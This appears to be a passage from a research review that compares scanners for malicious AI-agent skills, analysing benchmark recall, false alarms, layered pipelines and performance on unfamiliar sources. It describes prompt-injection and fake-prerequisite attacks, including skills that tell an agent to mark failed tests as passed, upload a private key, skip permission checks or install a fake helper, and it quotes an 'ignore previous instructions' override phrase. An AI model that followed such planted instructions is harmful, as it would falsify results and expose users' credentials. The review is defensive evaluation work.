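In their abstract, Guo and colleagues write that the strongest scanner has 98.4% recall on code injection "yet collapses on prompt-injection and agent-control attacks". Their own detailed results contradict this. The 98.4% is Sentry's recall on the whole collection, of which it missed 64 skills. There are at least 1,300 prompt injections in the collection, so even if all 64 misses had been prompt injections, its recall on them would have been about 95%. The rates by attack type show the actual figure:

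| Scanner | Code injection | Mixed attacks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Cisco, with language model | 96.5% | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 99.1% | 74.8% |
| Cisco, static | 46.9% | 72.0% | 18.7% |

The other scanners do fall sharply on prompt injection, and the abstract seems to have attached their weakness to Sentry.

These rates also appear to leave out the real skills from ClawHub. For Cisco's scanner with a language model, they imply about 273 misses among the generated skills. Its 98.2% recall on the 703 real skills adds 13 misses, for a total of 286, close to the reported 287. The same calculation also matches the reported totals for Sentry and AI-Infra-Guard, and it wouldn't if the table already included the real skills. So the 97.6% doesn't cover fake prerequisites in the real skills.

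Sentry has high recall but raises false alarms on almost one in four popular skills. MalSkillBench counts any flag on a malicious skill as a success, even if the flag is for something unrelated to the attack. A scanner that flags 23% of benign skills would therefore probably get about 23% recall without detecting any attacks. This makes low recall scores much weaker evidence of detection, but it hardly affects Sentry's score because Sentry flagged nearly every malicious skill.

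### Attacks with no suspicious action

Of the 1,300 generated prompt injections, 940 target the agent's reasoning and 360 ask for concrete harms such as theft or running malware. Content manipulation, in which a skill makes the agent give false or biased answers, was especially hard to detect. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these attacks, and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1%. Cisco's scanner flagged popular benign skills slightly more often, at 36.6%, so its results are no evidence that it can recognise these attacks. Sentry caught over 91% of the attacks for every kind of harm.

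Guo and colleagues give a plausible reason for the difficulty. Benign skills also assign the agent a role and tell it how to answer, so the scanner has to determine whether such instructions serve the advertised task. If a shopping skill tells the agent to prefer one brand, that instruction could reflect honest advice or a payment from the manufacturer.

Rules missed most attacks written in prose. Without its language model, Sentry's scanner caught 5.1% of the attacks that took up one to three sentences and 8.5% of those that used the whole document as a cover, both below its 13.7% false-positive rate. Cisco's rules caught less than 21% of each kind of prompt injection, including injections written in invisible characters, but they caught 77.3% of mixed attacks, in which instructions in SKILL.md make the agent download a file that a script then runs. The rules were evidently matching explicit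 commands and code.

Guo and colleagues also tried six tools that other developers had built to detect prompt injection outside skills. Three flagged at least 96% of the malicious skills, but also at least 87% of the benign ones. Two, Llama Guard 3 and MELON, raised few false alarms but caught less than 15% of the malicious skills. The sixth, Prompt Guard 2, flagged a larger share of the benign skills (31%) than of the malicious ones (26%). These tools look for text that resembles a jailbreak or an attempt to override earlier instructions, so they can flag a long, harmless skill full of commands to the agent and miss a malicious one that politely asks it to install a helper.

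### The real fake prerequisites

The 703 real skills come closer to testing social engineering. Guo and colleagues label 609 of them as malware delivery, and 607 use a fake prerequisite. The two groups are probably almost the same skills. Four scanners had these results on the 609:

| Scanner | Malware-delivery skills caught |
|---|---|
| Cisco, with language model | 100% |
| VirusTotal | 99.3% |
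| Sentry, full | 97.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 72.9% |

High scores on these 609 skills don't show that fake prerequisites are nearly a solved problem, because a scanner could evidently do very well on them without understanding the deception, at least once other people had reported the campaigns. VirusTotal scored well even though it doesn't consider whether a video skill needs a helper program. Guo and colleagues attribute its success to known programs, download chains and packages. It caught 9.1% of real skills that stole credentials by other means.

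The language-model scanners may have had similar help. Many of the skills are near copies, and they often repeat the same invented program name, openclaw-agent, or link to a password-protected archive. A new attacker could avoid both. AI-Infra-Guard's lower score also shows that a language model can miss even a familiar trick. Guo and colleagues think it had too little to reason about when a skill contained only a short description and the name of a fake package.

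The generated skills don't fill this gap. The closest equivalents to a fake prerequisite are the prompt injections that deliver malware (36 skills) or run remote code (41 skills). Together they make up 2% of the malicious collection, and the published recall figures don't cover them separately. The generator's examples for these skills were malicious Python packages, so they included no phishing messages or fake prerequisites from real attacks.

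### AgentTrap: unsafe steps inside ordinary work

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing et al., 2026) uses a smaller set whose attacks are closer to social engineering. It pairs ordinary requests, such as editing a presentation or drafting an email, with 91 malicious and 50 benign skills. Ten of the malicious skills were popular downloads from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to widely used benign skills. One of their ten attack methods is to present an unsafe step in SKILL.md as required setup, validation or compliance, as the fake prerequisite does.

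Before any agent ran the skills, six scanners examined the files:

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Benign skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap's own LLM judge | 80 | 2 |
| LLM judge from the academic SkillScan study | 50 | 4 |
| LLM judge adapted from Liu and colleagues | 44 | 3 |
| Regular expressions | 31 | 7 |
| Cisco, static | 26 | 5 |
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |

The best outside scanner caught 55% of the 91 malicious skills in AgentTrap's test, far below the leading scores on MalSkillBench. AgentTrap's own judge caught 88% using the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. But the team that designed the attacks also wrote the judge's prompt, drawing on reports of real agent failures and its own expert analysis of plausible attacks. The judge's advantage may therefore shrink on attacks designed by other people. The test set is also small, so a measured recall of 55% is compatible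 with a true rate of roughly 45% to 65%.

VirusTotal scored zero because the tests contained little known malware for an antivirus engine to recognise. Zhuang and colleagues had made the tests safe by replacing dangerous destinations with inactive addresses and using fake credentials. VirusTotal's score seems to depend mostly on whether a test contains known malware.

Zhuang and colleagues found that agents running the skills resisted openly hostile instructions better than attacks that looked like configuration. Relatively few prompt-injection attacks succeeded, and several agents identified the untrusted instructions. Attacks that changed system settings or connected new services succeeded more often because they resembled normal setup work. A prompt-injection score could therefore overstate how well an agent, and perhaps a scanner built on the same model, handles a malicious step presented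 as a believable prerequisite. The scanner totals combine all ten methods, so they can't confirm this for scanners.

### SkillSecurer: finding the attack itself

Mecca and colleagues compared SkillSecurer, their single-prompt scanner, with three others on the same 345 attacks (180 generated and 165 from Skill-Inject). They counted separately how often each scanner flagged the skill and how often it identified the attack. SkillSpector is an open-source scanner from NVIDIA.

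| Scanner | Language model | Generated: flagged | Generated: attack identified | Skill-Inject: flagged | Skill-Inject: attack identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | None | 7% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| SkillSpector | None | 41% | 25–26% | 80% | 30–32% |
| Cisco | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96% | 94% | 100% | 79% |
| SkillSpector | Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 54–94% | 96% | 47–86% |
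| SkillSecurer | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without a language model, SkillSpector flagged 80% of the Skill-Inject skills but pointed to the attack in fewer than a third. A test that counts only flags would therefore overstate how well it detects attacks. Cisco's rules flagged one of 165 skills, which contained the phrase "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS".

The figures are ranges because some reports were too vague to show whether the scanner had found the inserted attack. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each of the other scanners' findings referred to that attack, and the upper figure includes plausible but unconfirmed matches. Human reviewers agreed with its judgment in 52 of the 64 cases they checked, and most of the disagreements were about AI-Infra-Guard's findings.

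Some of the generated attacks use plain-language deception. In a skill for disaster-recovery drills, the inserted text told the agent to change every failed result to a pass, supposedly for compliance reporting, and contained no command or web address. A skill for home fermentation told the agent to upload the user's private login key as a backup "required for remote monitoring". This attack did include a command, but the false reason is social engineering.

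Mecca and colleagues classify the disaster-recovery attack as prompt hijacking, a category with 20 cases. With Claude Sonnet 5, SkillSecurer and SkillSpector each identified all 20, and Cisco's scanner identified 19. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, SkillSecurer identified 17, SkillSpector 13 and Cisco's scanner 11. The sample is small but the drop is large, so the choice of model probably matters a great deal when an attack is almost entirely prose.

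The best results here are much higher than those from AgentTrap. Claude Sonnet 5 is probably part of the reason, but the attacks differ too. The generated set also somewhat favours SkillSecurer, because Mecca and colleagues started only from skills in which the scanner had found no problems.

### Why Snyk reports prompt injection in 91% of malicious skills

In Snyk's *Technical Report*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) say that 91% of 76 confirmed malicious skills use prompt injection, while Guo and colleagues describe it as nearly absent from their 703 real skills. Both sets come largely or entirely from ClawHub, so most of the disagreement is probably due to differences in how the two studies label skills.

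Snyk defines prompt injection as hidden or deceptive instructions outside a skill's stated purpose, which is broad enough to include a fake prerequisite. It also allows several labels per skill. Its detectors flagged all 76 skills for malicious code and suspicious downloads, and about 69 for prompt injection as well. Guo and colleagues give each skill only one attack type and one harm, and they seem to have based most of these labels on the malware the attack ultimately delivers.

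Other studies divide the attacks differently again. The video-summary skill would probably get these labels:

| Study | Labels per skill | Probable label for the video skill |
|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Several | Prompt injection, suspicious download and perhaps malicious code |
| Guo and colleagues | One attack type and one harm | Code injection, malware delivery |
| Liu and colleagues | Several | Remote script execution, plus behaviour manipulation if it hides the step from the user |
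| Etteib and colleagues | One main goal | Malicious installer |

Statistics on prompt injection can therefore leave out a common attack. Of the 82 disguised malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues sorted by goal, 34 (41%) were malicious installers, and they classed none of these as prompt injection.

The 91% is the rate at which Snyk's own detector fired, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat each alarm as evidence that the skill used the technique. Snyk staff confirmed that the 76 skills were malicious, but they started from skills that Snyk's scanners had already flagged, so the sample excludes any attack the scanners missed. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how common prompt injection is among malicious skills, and the report's claim of 90% to 100% recall for its most serious detectors is partly circular. Snyk also sells security products, so it has an interest in showing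 that ordinary malware scanners aren't enough.

On MalSkillBench, Snyk Agent Scan caught 77.2% of the real skills and 28.7% of the whole collection. These results may not apply to the detectors in Snyk's report, because the two studies may have tested different versions or settings. Guo and colleagues list the scanner as using static rules, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an engine that combines rules with several LLM judges.

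The boundaries also affect which scanners a study includes. Truong-Le and colleagues left Snyk Agent Scan out of their comparison of malicious-skill scanners because they considered it mainly a tool for detecting prompt injection and vulnerabilities.

### What a direct test would need

The few categories that name social engineering contain almost no data. Chen and colleagues had three samples in theirs. Mecca and colleagues assigned deceptive descriptions and exaggerated capabilities to "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", a category from a standard list of agent risks. When they scanned 954 popular skills, none of their 289 findings fell into that category. Popular skills may rarely contain such deception, or the scanner may have classified it under another category.

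Relabelling an existing collection would be an easy way to start, but Mecca and colleagues report that MalSkillBench's public release lacks the labels and sandbox evidence for individual skills. The labels would also have to describe the persuasion. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a test of agents that read email, labels six persuasion techniques, such as authority and urgency, and compares each with the attacks that agents failed to detect. A similar test for skills could record whether the text targets the agent or the user, what false reason it gives, and whether it contains an explicit command.

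Larger collections don't solve the problem by themselves. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which is separate from MalSkillBench, reports recall by attack category for 4,983 malicious skills, but cautions that differences between categories may come from the sources of the skills as well as from the scanners. If most skills in a category are copies from a single campaign, a scanner's recall for that category mainly shows whether it recognises that campaign.

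Testing scanners on pairs of skills would give a clearer answer. Two versions of the video skill could be identical except that one requires a well-known helper from its official page and the other requires an unknown program from an attacker's address. A scanner that flags both versions detects the download but not the deception.

*RuntimeTickets* (2026) uses pairs of this kind but categorises them by harm, not persuasion. Cisco's scanner blocked every attack that sent data out but none that suppressed a safeguard. SkillSpector missed only one of the safeguard attacks, but it also blocked between 47% and 88% of the benign versions in each of four harm categories. Its high recall is therefore little evidence that it can tell an attack from a legitimate skill that does similar work.

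## What does each method add when they are combined?

Scanners combine methods in two main ways. In a sequence, a fast, cheap check runs on every skill, and its result determines which skills get a slower or more expensive check. In joint reasoning, a single judge, usually a language model, assesses the results of several checks together.

A later check in a sequence can clear a skill that the first check flagged, but it never receives a skill that the first check let through. A joint judge can flag a skill for a combination of findings that each look harmless alone. It also takes more computation, because every check has to run before the judge can start.

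### SkillSieve's three layers

Hou and Yang tested SkillSieve on 55 malicious and 335 benign skills. Its three layers run in sequence: the rules, the four questions and the panel of three models described earlier. Some of the counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| Layers used | Malicious skills flagged (of 55) | Benign skills flagged (of 335) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
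| Rules | 55 | 106 | 0.342 | 1.000 |
| Rules and questions | 55 | 28 | 0.663 | 1.000 |
| Rules, questions and panel | 52 | 5 | 0.912 | 0.945 |

The questions cleared 78 false alarms without clearing any malicious skills. The panel cleared another 23 false alarms, but also three malicious skills. All three models must have voted those three safe, because the scanner holds a skill for human review if they still disagree after a second vote. They still disagreed on four skills, the malicious grok-scraper and three benign ones, so three of the five remaining false alarms were already due for human review.

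The first layer's perfect recall is weak evidence that it would catch other malicious skills, because Hou and Yang chose its threshold using the same 55 skills on which they measured recall. The lowest-scoring malicious skill scored 0.35, so setting the threshold at 0.3 guaranteed 100% recall on that set. Prioritising recall is sensible for an opening filter, since no later layer can recover a skill it discards. The scanner also caught all 100 disguised attacks that they built, but every one carried a payload for stealing credentials, hidden by encoding, delays and similar tricks. The test did not include attacks that simply ask for a helper to be installed.

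To measure costs, Hou and Yang ran the rules on 49,592 ClawHub skills. This took 31 minutes on a $440 single-board computer, and 6,871 skills (13.9%) needed a remote model. The expected cost per skill is

E = c₁ + p₂(c₂ + p₃c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of the three layers, p₂ is the share of skills that reach the second layer, and p₃ is the share of those that go on to the panel. The rules cost nothing in API fees, p₂ is 0.14, and the part in brackets is about $0.04. The average is therefore 0.14 × $0.04 = $0.0056, or roughly $0.006.

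Scanning the whole archive would cost an estimated $297, compared with $496 if a single model read every skill. The filter kept 86% of the skills away from remote models but saved only 40% of the money, because each skill it sent on cost about four times as much as a single reading.

Optionally, a trained classifier can label the most suspicious skills malicious before any language model reads them. In the 390-skill test, this further cut the number of skills needing a remote model, from 161 to 109, but added two false alarms. Hou and Yang decided against letting the classifier clear skills early, because at every threshold they tried, it cleared some malicious skills whose authors were not in its training data.

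The later layers are good at clearing false alarms, as a small test on another platform shows. The rules flagged 14 of 52 packages for Feishu, a workplace messaging service, and the questions cleared 13 of those. One of the 13 was an email tool whose security notes quoted "Ignore previous instructions" as an example of text to block.

### The arithmetic of lost recall

Let r be the share of malicious skills that the first filter sends on, and j the share of those that the later judge catches. The recall of the whole sequence is

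R = r × j.

The combined recall R can't exceed the filter's recall r, because the judge's recall j is at most 1. Suppose a marketplace receives 100 prompt injections and its filter sends 42 of them to the judge. A judge that catches 90% of what it receives finds about 38, and a perfect judge finds all 42. The other 58 get through in both cases because the judge never receives them.

SkillsMetric detected 42% of prompt injections in a test of only 12 samples. Chen and colleagues propose using their rules to score every skill, having a language model review those above a low threshold, and automatically blocking any that score 45 or more. They estimate that the model would read only about 2% of skills, making the process about 50 times cheaper than having a model review everything. But if the 42% detection rate is roughly right, most prompt injections would be among the 98% of skills that the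 model never reads.

In a better-supported example from MalSkillBench, Cisco's rules alone caught 18.7% of the benchmark's generated prompt injections, far fewer than the same scanner caught with a language model. The model must therefore have read skills that the rules had not flagged. If it had read only flagged skills, the two together could have caught at most 18.7% of the attacks, or about 243 of 1,300.

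A filter misses fewer attacks if it passes more skills on for further checking. SkillSieve's rules pass on about 14% of real skills, while SkillsMetric flags 1.75% at its default threshold of 25. Lowering that threshold to 10 would pass on 17.6%, ten times as many. Chen and colleagues don't report how many more attacks this would catch. It would probably catch few additional attacks that delete the user's files, since none of the scanner's stages responded to those.

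### Sampling the skills that the filter passed

A marketplace could also send the judge a random sample of the skills that the filter let through. Suppose it has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, and the filter flags 42% of the malicious ones and 2% of the rest. The judge then receives about 2,060 flagged skills, 67 of them malicious, and the filter lets through the other 93 malicious skills. Adding a random 5% of the skills the filter let through would give the judge about 4,900 more, including four or five of the 93. The judge would review more than three times as many skills, and the highest possible recall would rise from 42% to 45%.

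Sampling is therefore an expensive way to catch attacks, but it can estimate how many the filter misses. If the judge finds five malicious skills in the 5% sample, the filter probably passed about 100 in total. Because five is a small count, the real number could be anywhere from about 30 to over 200, and higher still if the judge missed some in the sample. Sampling also gives every published skill some chance of a closer look, even if its author has reworded it until an open-source filter lets it through.

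### A first filter that reads the text

The first filter can be a small language model instead of a set of rules. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained one in *SkillScreen*. It reads SKILL.md together with the fixed sentence "This AI agent skill is malicious" and scores how well the text supports that sentence. It writes no explanation, so it can score 1,000 skills in about four and a half minutes on part of one graphics card.

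Huang and colleagues set their filter's threshold to catch 99% of malicious skills in a validation set. This suits a first stage, because a later judge can clear benign skills that the filter flags but cannot catch malicious skills that it lets through. On 1,500 malicious skills whose attack structures were absent from the training data, the filter caught about 99%, while flagging between 20% and 24% of the benign skills. SkillSpector, a rule-based scanner, caught 10.5% of the same malicious skills at its default setting. If it had been the first stage, no sequence could have caught more than 10.5% of them.

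They also gave the model SkillSpector's rule-based findings along with SKILL.md. This made no measurable difference to its accuracy on these skills, and the extra scan took almost 14 minutes for 1,947 skills. Rules may be more useful for the scripts, which the model doesn't read. When Huang and colleagues moved the commands of malicious skills into a separate script and made the wording neutral, the filter sent on 87.0% of the skills, down from 99.8%. A marketplace could run this model on the text and rules on the scripts, and send on any skill that either flags.

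A filter like this still needs a second stage. With a false-positive rate of about 21%, its precision would be 34% if one skill in ten were malicious, and 4.5% if one in a hundred were.

The judge that follows the filter can then limit R, because a low j reduces R as much as a low r does. In a harder test, on skills from sources that the model had not seen in training, GPT-5.5 alone caught 42.8% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 1% of the benign ones. Huang and colleagues calculate that putting GPT-5.5 after their filter would give a recall of 42.7%. The filter would lose almost nothing, but GPT-5.5 is a cautious judge and would clear more than half of the attacks.

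### Sending every skill's text to a judge

The simplest way to avoid missing malicious skills at the first stage is to have a cheap model read every skill and save the expensive methods for those it flags as doubtful. Etteib and colleagues estimate that reading a skill in full costs less than a tenth of a cent. That is about a tenth of SkillSieve's average cost per skill, even though SkillSieve's models read only one skill in seven.

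Etteib and colleagues' scanner, Locate-and-Judge, filters passages instead of whole skills, so every skill still reaches the judge. The filtering cuts the judge's average input from 1,878 tokens per skill to 660.

Choosing passages by keyword has the same limit as filtering skills with rules. In the laboratory test, counting keywords put the malicious passage among the top five in 18 of 21 skills, the same number as the attention method. Keeping ten passages raised the attention method's total to 20, but the keyword method's total stayed at 18 because it can't select a passage that contains no keywords.

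Etteib and colleagues suggest a second, full reading of only the few skills already flagged. This would miss the 22 malicious skills that only full reading caught, because Locate-and-Judge had not flagged them. To catch them, the second reading would have to cover every skill. Running both methods on the whole collection would have cost about $110.

### Weighing all the evidence together

Truong-Le and colleagues tested joint reasoning by giving the same judge different kinds of evidence about the same 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The judge is a group of language models in which one plans the investigation, several smaller ones carry out its tasks, and another weighs their findings and gives a verdict.

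| Evidence given to the judge | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content | 54 | 21 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Content and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Adding static findings to the skill's content cut the judge's recall almost in half, and it flagged only 31 of the 140 skills as malicious, compared with 75 before. Truong-Le and colleagues didn't test why, but the nature of the findings may explain the drop. They came from a set of 58,674 rules for detecting malware in general, and such rules raised about as many alerts on benign skills as on malicious ones. These rules also have little to match when an attack is an ordinary sentence. Under its instructions, the judge must cite evidence for its verdict and can't treat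 a sensitive operation alone as proof of malice. Given a list of weak findings that didn't mention the dangerous sentence, it could easily conclude that the skill was benign.

The design of the investigation may have made this worse. The planning model can start from the lines that the rules flagged. When there are no findings, the scanner relies on interpreting SKILL.md and background material about known attacks. The judge's median time fell from 320 seconds to 95 when it had static findings, which is consistent with a narrower search.

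Static evidence can also help a judge, depending on what it contains, and it seems to have helped in Wu and colleagues' test. Their lists of capabilities and data flows described what a skill could do, which a judge can compare with the skill's purpose. A match with a general malware rule often gives much less information about what the skill could do.

Runtime evidence brought the largest improvement, but part of it may have come from the sandbox agent's better reading of the skill rather than from running it. The cautious agent in the sandbox was Claude Opus 4.8, probably a stronger model than the judge's Qwen3.5 122B and its 8-billion-parameter helpers. The evidence included Claude's reasons for refusing steps, so the judge also had Claude's judgment to draw on. Giving the judge Claude's written assessment of SKILL.md, without running the skill, would show how much the run itself contributed.

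With static findings added to the runtime evidence, the judge caught five more malicious skills, still caught all those it had caught before, and raised no new false alarms. So static findings seem to have helped the judge when it had runtime evidence, although they hurt it when it had none. The evidence for this is thin, because five changes would all go the same way about one time in 16 even if static findings made no real difference, and Truong-Le and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

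### How the runtime evidence becomes a score

Before the judge sees the runtime evidence, fixed rules turn it into a score from 0 to 100. Each suspicious pattern starts at 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The scanner then multiplies this by a factor that depends on how good the evidence is:

| Evidence for the pattern | Multiplier | Limit on the result |
|---|---|---|
| A security remark by the agent with no source in the skill | 0.45 | At most 25 |
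| A weak supporting sign, not observed in the run | 0.50 | At most 25 |
| An intended action with no good source | 0.55 | At most 30 |
| An intended action traced to a line or command in the skill | 0.70 | None |
| A dangerous step traced to the skill and blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 |
| An action observed in the run | 1.00 | None |
| An action confirmed by several independent records | 1.15 | None |

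No pattern can score more than 100. If e₁ is the highest of the adjusted scores, the total is

S = min(100, e₁ + 0.1 × (sum of the other scores) + B),

where B is a bonus of 0, 5, 10 or 15 points that depends on how many independent groups of evidence there are. A total of 35 or more counts as malicious.

Suppose the sandbox agent refuses to run the video skill's "transcript helper", and the scanner traces the request to lines 12 and 13 of SKILL.md. This is a high-severity pattern with a blocked dangerous step, so it scores 100 × 0.85 = 85. Suppose another line tells the agent to skip its usual permission check, a medium-severity pattern that scores 70 × 0.70 = 49. With a bonus of 5 points, the total is

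S = 85 + 0.1 × 49 + 5 = 94.9.

If the agent had only remarked that the skill seemed unsafe, and the scanner had found no line supporting this, the first pattern would have scored 45 points. The limit would have reduced that to 25, which isn't enough on its own to flag the skill. The system therefore gives a refusal much more weight when the scanner finds the sentence that caused it.

The formula reflects its designers' judgment, and Truong-Le and colleagues didn't test how different numbers would change the results. A blocked dangerous step can score at most 100 × 0.85 = 85, and the formula raises any lower score to 85, so every such step scores 85 whatever its severity.

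The judge can also call a skill malicious despite a low score. A skill called research-lookup scored 27.5, below the threshold, but the judge called it malicious and gave it a final score of 92. The skill used its maker's documented installation command and sent an access key to the service that needed it. In one finding, the judge described the installation command as a benign setup step, but in another it listed the same kind of command as remote code execution. So the judge can use joint reasoning to collect the right evidence about a prerequisite and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

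### The comparison with Cisco's scanner, and the running time

Truong-Le and colleagues also ran Cisco's scanner with a language model on the same 140 skills. It caught 68 of the malicious skills, as many as their full system, but flagged 40 of the 60 benign ones, while the full system flagged five.

The difference can't be attributed to joint reasoning, because the systems differ in too many other ways. Cisco's scanner used Qwen3 8B, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters as the model that gave the final verdicts in the other system. The scanner also had no sandbox evidence from Claude and no background material on known attacks. Qwen3 8B may even have hurt Cisco's results, since the scanner caught more malicious skills (73) and flagged fewer benign ones (33) without it. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. Running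 both systems with the same model would remove one of these differences.

The full system is also slow. On a cluster of eight A100 graphics processors, the judge took a median of 109 seconds per skill and an average of 156, and 5% of the skills took more than 434 seconds. These times leave out the static scan and the sandbox run, which could take up to 300 seconds. If it handled one skill at a time at the average speed, the judge would need about 153 days for the 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang, Ying and colleagues collected.

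A filter that forwarded 14% of the skills, as SkillSieve's does, would cut this to about three weeks. Joint reasoning on a large marketplace would therefore probably be the last step of a sequence, and its recall would again depend on which skills the first filter forwarded.

### Combining verdicts from separate tools

A cheaper idea is to take existing tools that each cover half of the problem and combine their verdicts. Guo and colleagues tried this on MalSkillBench with five scanners built for software packages and the six prompt-injection detectors described earlier. The package scanners did poorly alone:

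| Package scanner | Recall | Benign skills flagged (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| SAP-DT | 99.5% | 3,858 |
| OSSGadget | 97.3% | 3,587 |
| Bandit4Mal | 36.2% | 242 |
| GuardDog | 15.4% | 49 |
| MalGuard-MLP | 15.1% | 4 |

Guo and colleagues then paired each package scanner with each prompt-injection detector. Under an OR rule, which flags a skill if either tool does, several pairs reached 100% recall, but the pairs with the highest recall also flagged nearly all the benign skills. OSSGadget with NeMo Guardrails, for example, caught 99.2% of the malicious skills and flagged 96.4% of the benign ones. An OR rule makes more sense as a first step, when a judge can clear false alarms later, but this pair would still send the judge nearly every skill.

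Under an AND rule, which flags a skill only when both tools flag it, some pairs raised no false alarms but caught 5% of the malicious skills or fewer. The few pairs that caught more than 90% still flagged at least 80% of the benign skills.

In a more favourable test, Guo and colleagues started with a good skill scanner and used one tool of each kind to adjust its verdicts. They reported the best pair for each rule, which overstates the benefit of combining tools, yet the gains were still negligible. Flagging a skill if any of the three tools flagged it changed Sentry's F1 from 88.6% to 88.5%. Keeping AI-Infra-Guard's flags only when at least one other tool agreed raised its F1 from 85.6% to 85.9%. When all three had to agree, the false-positive rate fell below 2%, but recall fell to about 36%.

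Guo and colleagues attribute this to information that the verdicts don't contain. For example, a backup tool and a calculator could include the same script, which uploads the user's documents, and the same instruction to run it after every task. A package scanner that looks only for dangerous code would give both skills the same verdict, as would a detector that looks only for hostile commands. Any rule that combines the two verdicts must then treat the skills alike. To separate them, a scanner has to compare the upload with what each skill is supposed to do, which requires the text and the code themselves, not just a yes or no from each tool.

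The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't rule out every simple combination. The tools were built for other purposes, and the rules used only their yes-or-no verdicts. A fixed formula might work better if it combined detailed findings from scanners made for skills. Truong-Le and colleagues note that they never compared their judge with a simpler way of combining the same evidence. Their results show that better evidence helped a language model decide, but a formula given the same evidence might have done as well.

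## Do the measured detection rates hold outside the test sets?

Detection rates often don't hold outside the test sets. A scanner's results can change completely on a different collection of skills, or if the tester changes which alerts count as detections. If malicious skills are rare enough, most of the skills a scanner flags will be harmless, even with the same recall and false-positive rate.

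### Testing on unfamiliar sources

For *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered skills from 13 public sources, 11 of which supplied malicious ones. They removed exact copies and copies that differed only in formatting, which cut the number of malicious records from 8,414 to 7,539. They also dropped any skill that one source labelled malicious and another labelled benign. That left 9,740 skills, 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign.

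They used this collection to train and test simple text classifiers. The best one looks at the words and two-word phrases in SKILL.md, gives each a weight for or against malice, and adds up the weights. It doesn't read the skill's scripts. They divided the skills between training and testing in three ways:

- In the random split, a random fifth of the skills went into the test.
- In the structural split, they first sorted the malicious skills into 4,588 families with similar text and layout, and kept each family wholly in one part of the data. Two YouTube summary skills with the same sections belonged to one family, although one of them had an extra block of prerequisites.
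- In the source split, they tested on three sources that had supplied no training data.

| Split | Macro-F1 | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.932 | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| Structural | 0.916 | 94.6% | 8.7% |
| Source | 0.665 | 95.6% | 62.4% |

In the source split, the classifier's macro-F1 was 0.665, the average of its F1 scores for malicious and benign skills. It caught 802 of 839 malicious skills but wrongly flagged 340 of 545 benign ones, so its precision on malicious skills was 70% (802/1,142) and its F1 was 0.810. It correctly passed the other 205 benign skills but also passed 37 malicious ones, which gives an F1 of 0.521 when benign skills are the class to find.

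Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign skills, matters because most of the test skills are malicious. A program that labelled every skill malicious would get an F1 of 0.870 for malicious skills in the random split, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.435 because its F1 for benign skills would be zero.

Keeping similar malicious skills out of the test made little difference, so the classifier wasn't succeeding mainly by recognising near copies. On new sources it still found almost all the malicious skills, and its recall fell by less than one percentage point. But it also flagged most of the benign skills, so recall alone overstates how well it worked on those sources.

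### Why an unfamiliar style looks malicious

Every collection of skills has its own style, because its skills may come from one marketplace, follow one template or share the phrasing of the model that generated them. If most of the benign training examples have the same style, a classifier can do well by learning that style, even though the style has nothing to do with safety.

The training data in the source split made this mistake easy. Of the 1,690 benign skills outside the three held-out sources, 1,643 (97%) came from a single collection, SkillTrustBench, while the malicious skills came from eight collections. The classifier had essentially one kind of benign skill to learn from, so it probably learned to flag anything that didn't resemble it.

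A benign skill for the website builder Wix shows the effect. The classifier flags a skill as malicious if its score is positive. After training on the random split, it gave the Wix skill −0.36 and correctly passed it. After training without data from the Wix skill's source, it gave the skill +0.51 and flagged it. The skill's text was the same both times, so only the training data can explain the change.

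Wang, Liu and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations for the high false-positive rate, the share of benign skills flagged as malicious. They first removed malicious skills until each part of the data had equal numbers of malicious and benign ones. The rate fell from 62.4% to 43.3%, so the surplus of malicious examples explained some of the false positives, but 43.3% is still very high. They also deleted leftovers from the generation of artificial attacks, such as an instruction to reproduce the original SKILL.md in full, which appeared in 1,771 skills and which a classifier could have used as a shortcut. Deleting them left the false-positive rate at 62.4%.

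A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but wouldn't restore the classifier's original performance. In the random split, a randomly chosen malicious skill scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one 98.6% of the time. In the source split this fell to 80.9%, so the scores of malicious and benign skills overlapped much more, and any threshold would produce more errors.

In a further test, the researchers held out one source at a time, and the false-positive rate ranged from 50% to 93% depending on the source. The worst case was AgentTrap, whose malicious skills are mostly altered versions of popular benign ones. There the classifier flagged 93% of the benign skills but only 67% of the malicious ones, which is worse than guessing.

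In the main source split, SkillHarm supplied 728 of the 839 malicious skills and no benign ones, while ATR Skill Security supplied 455 of the 545 benign skills and only 21 malicious ones. The recall therefore mostly reflects results on SkillHarm, and the false-positive rate those on ATR. Neither collection is a random sample of a marketplace, so a marketplace using this classifier shouldn't expect a false-positive rate of exactly 62.4%. But it should expect far more than the 9.4% from the random split, unless its own benign skills were in the training data.

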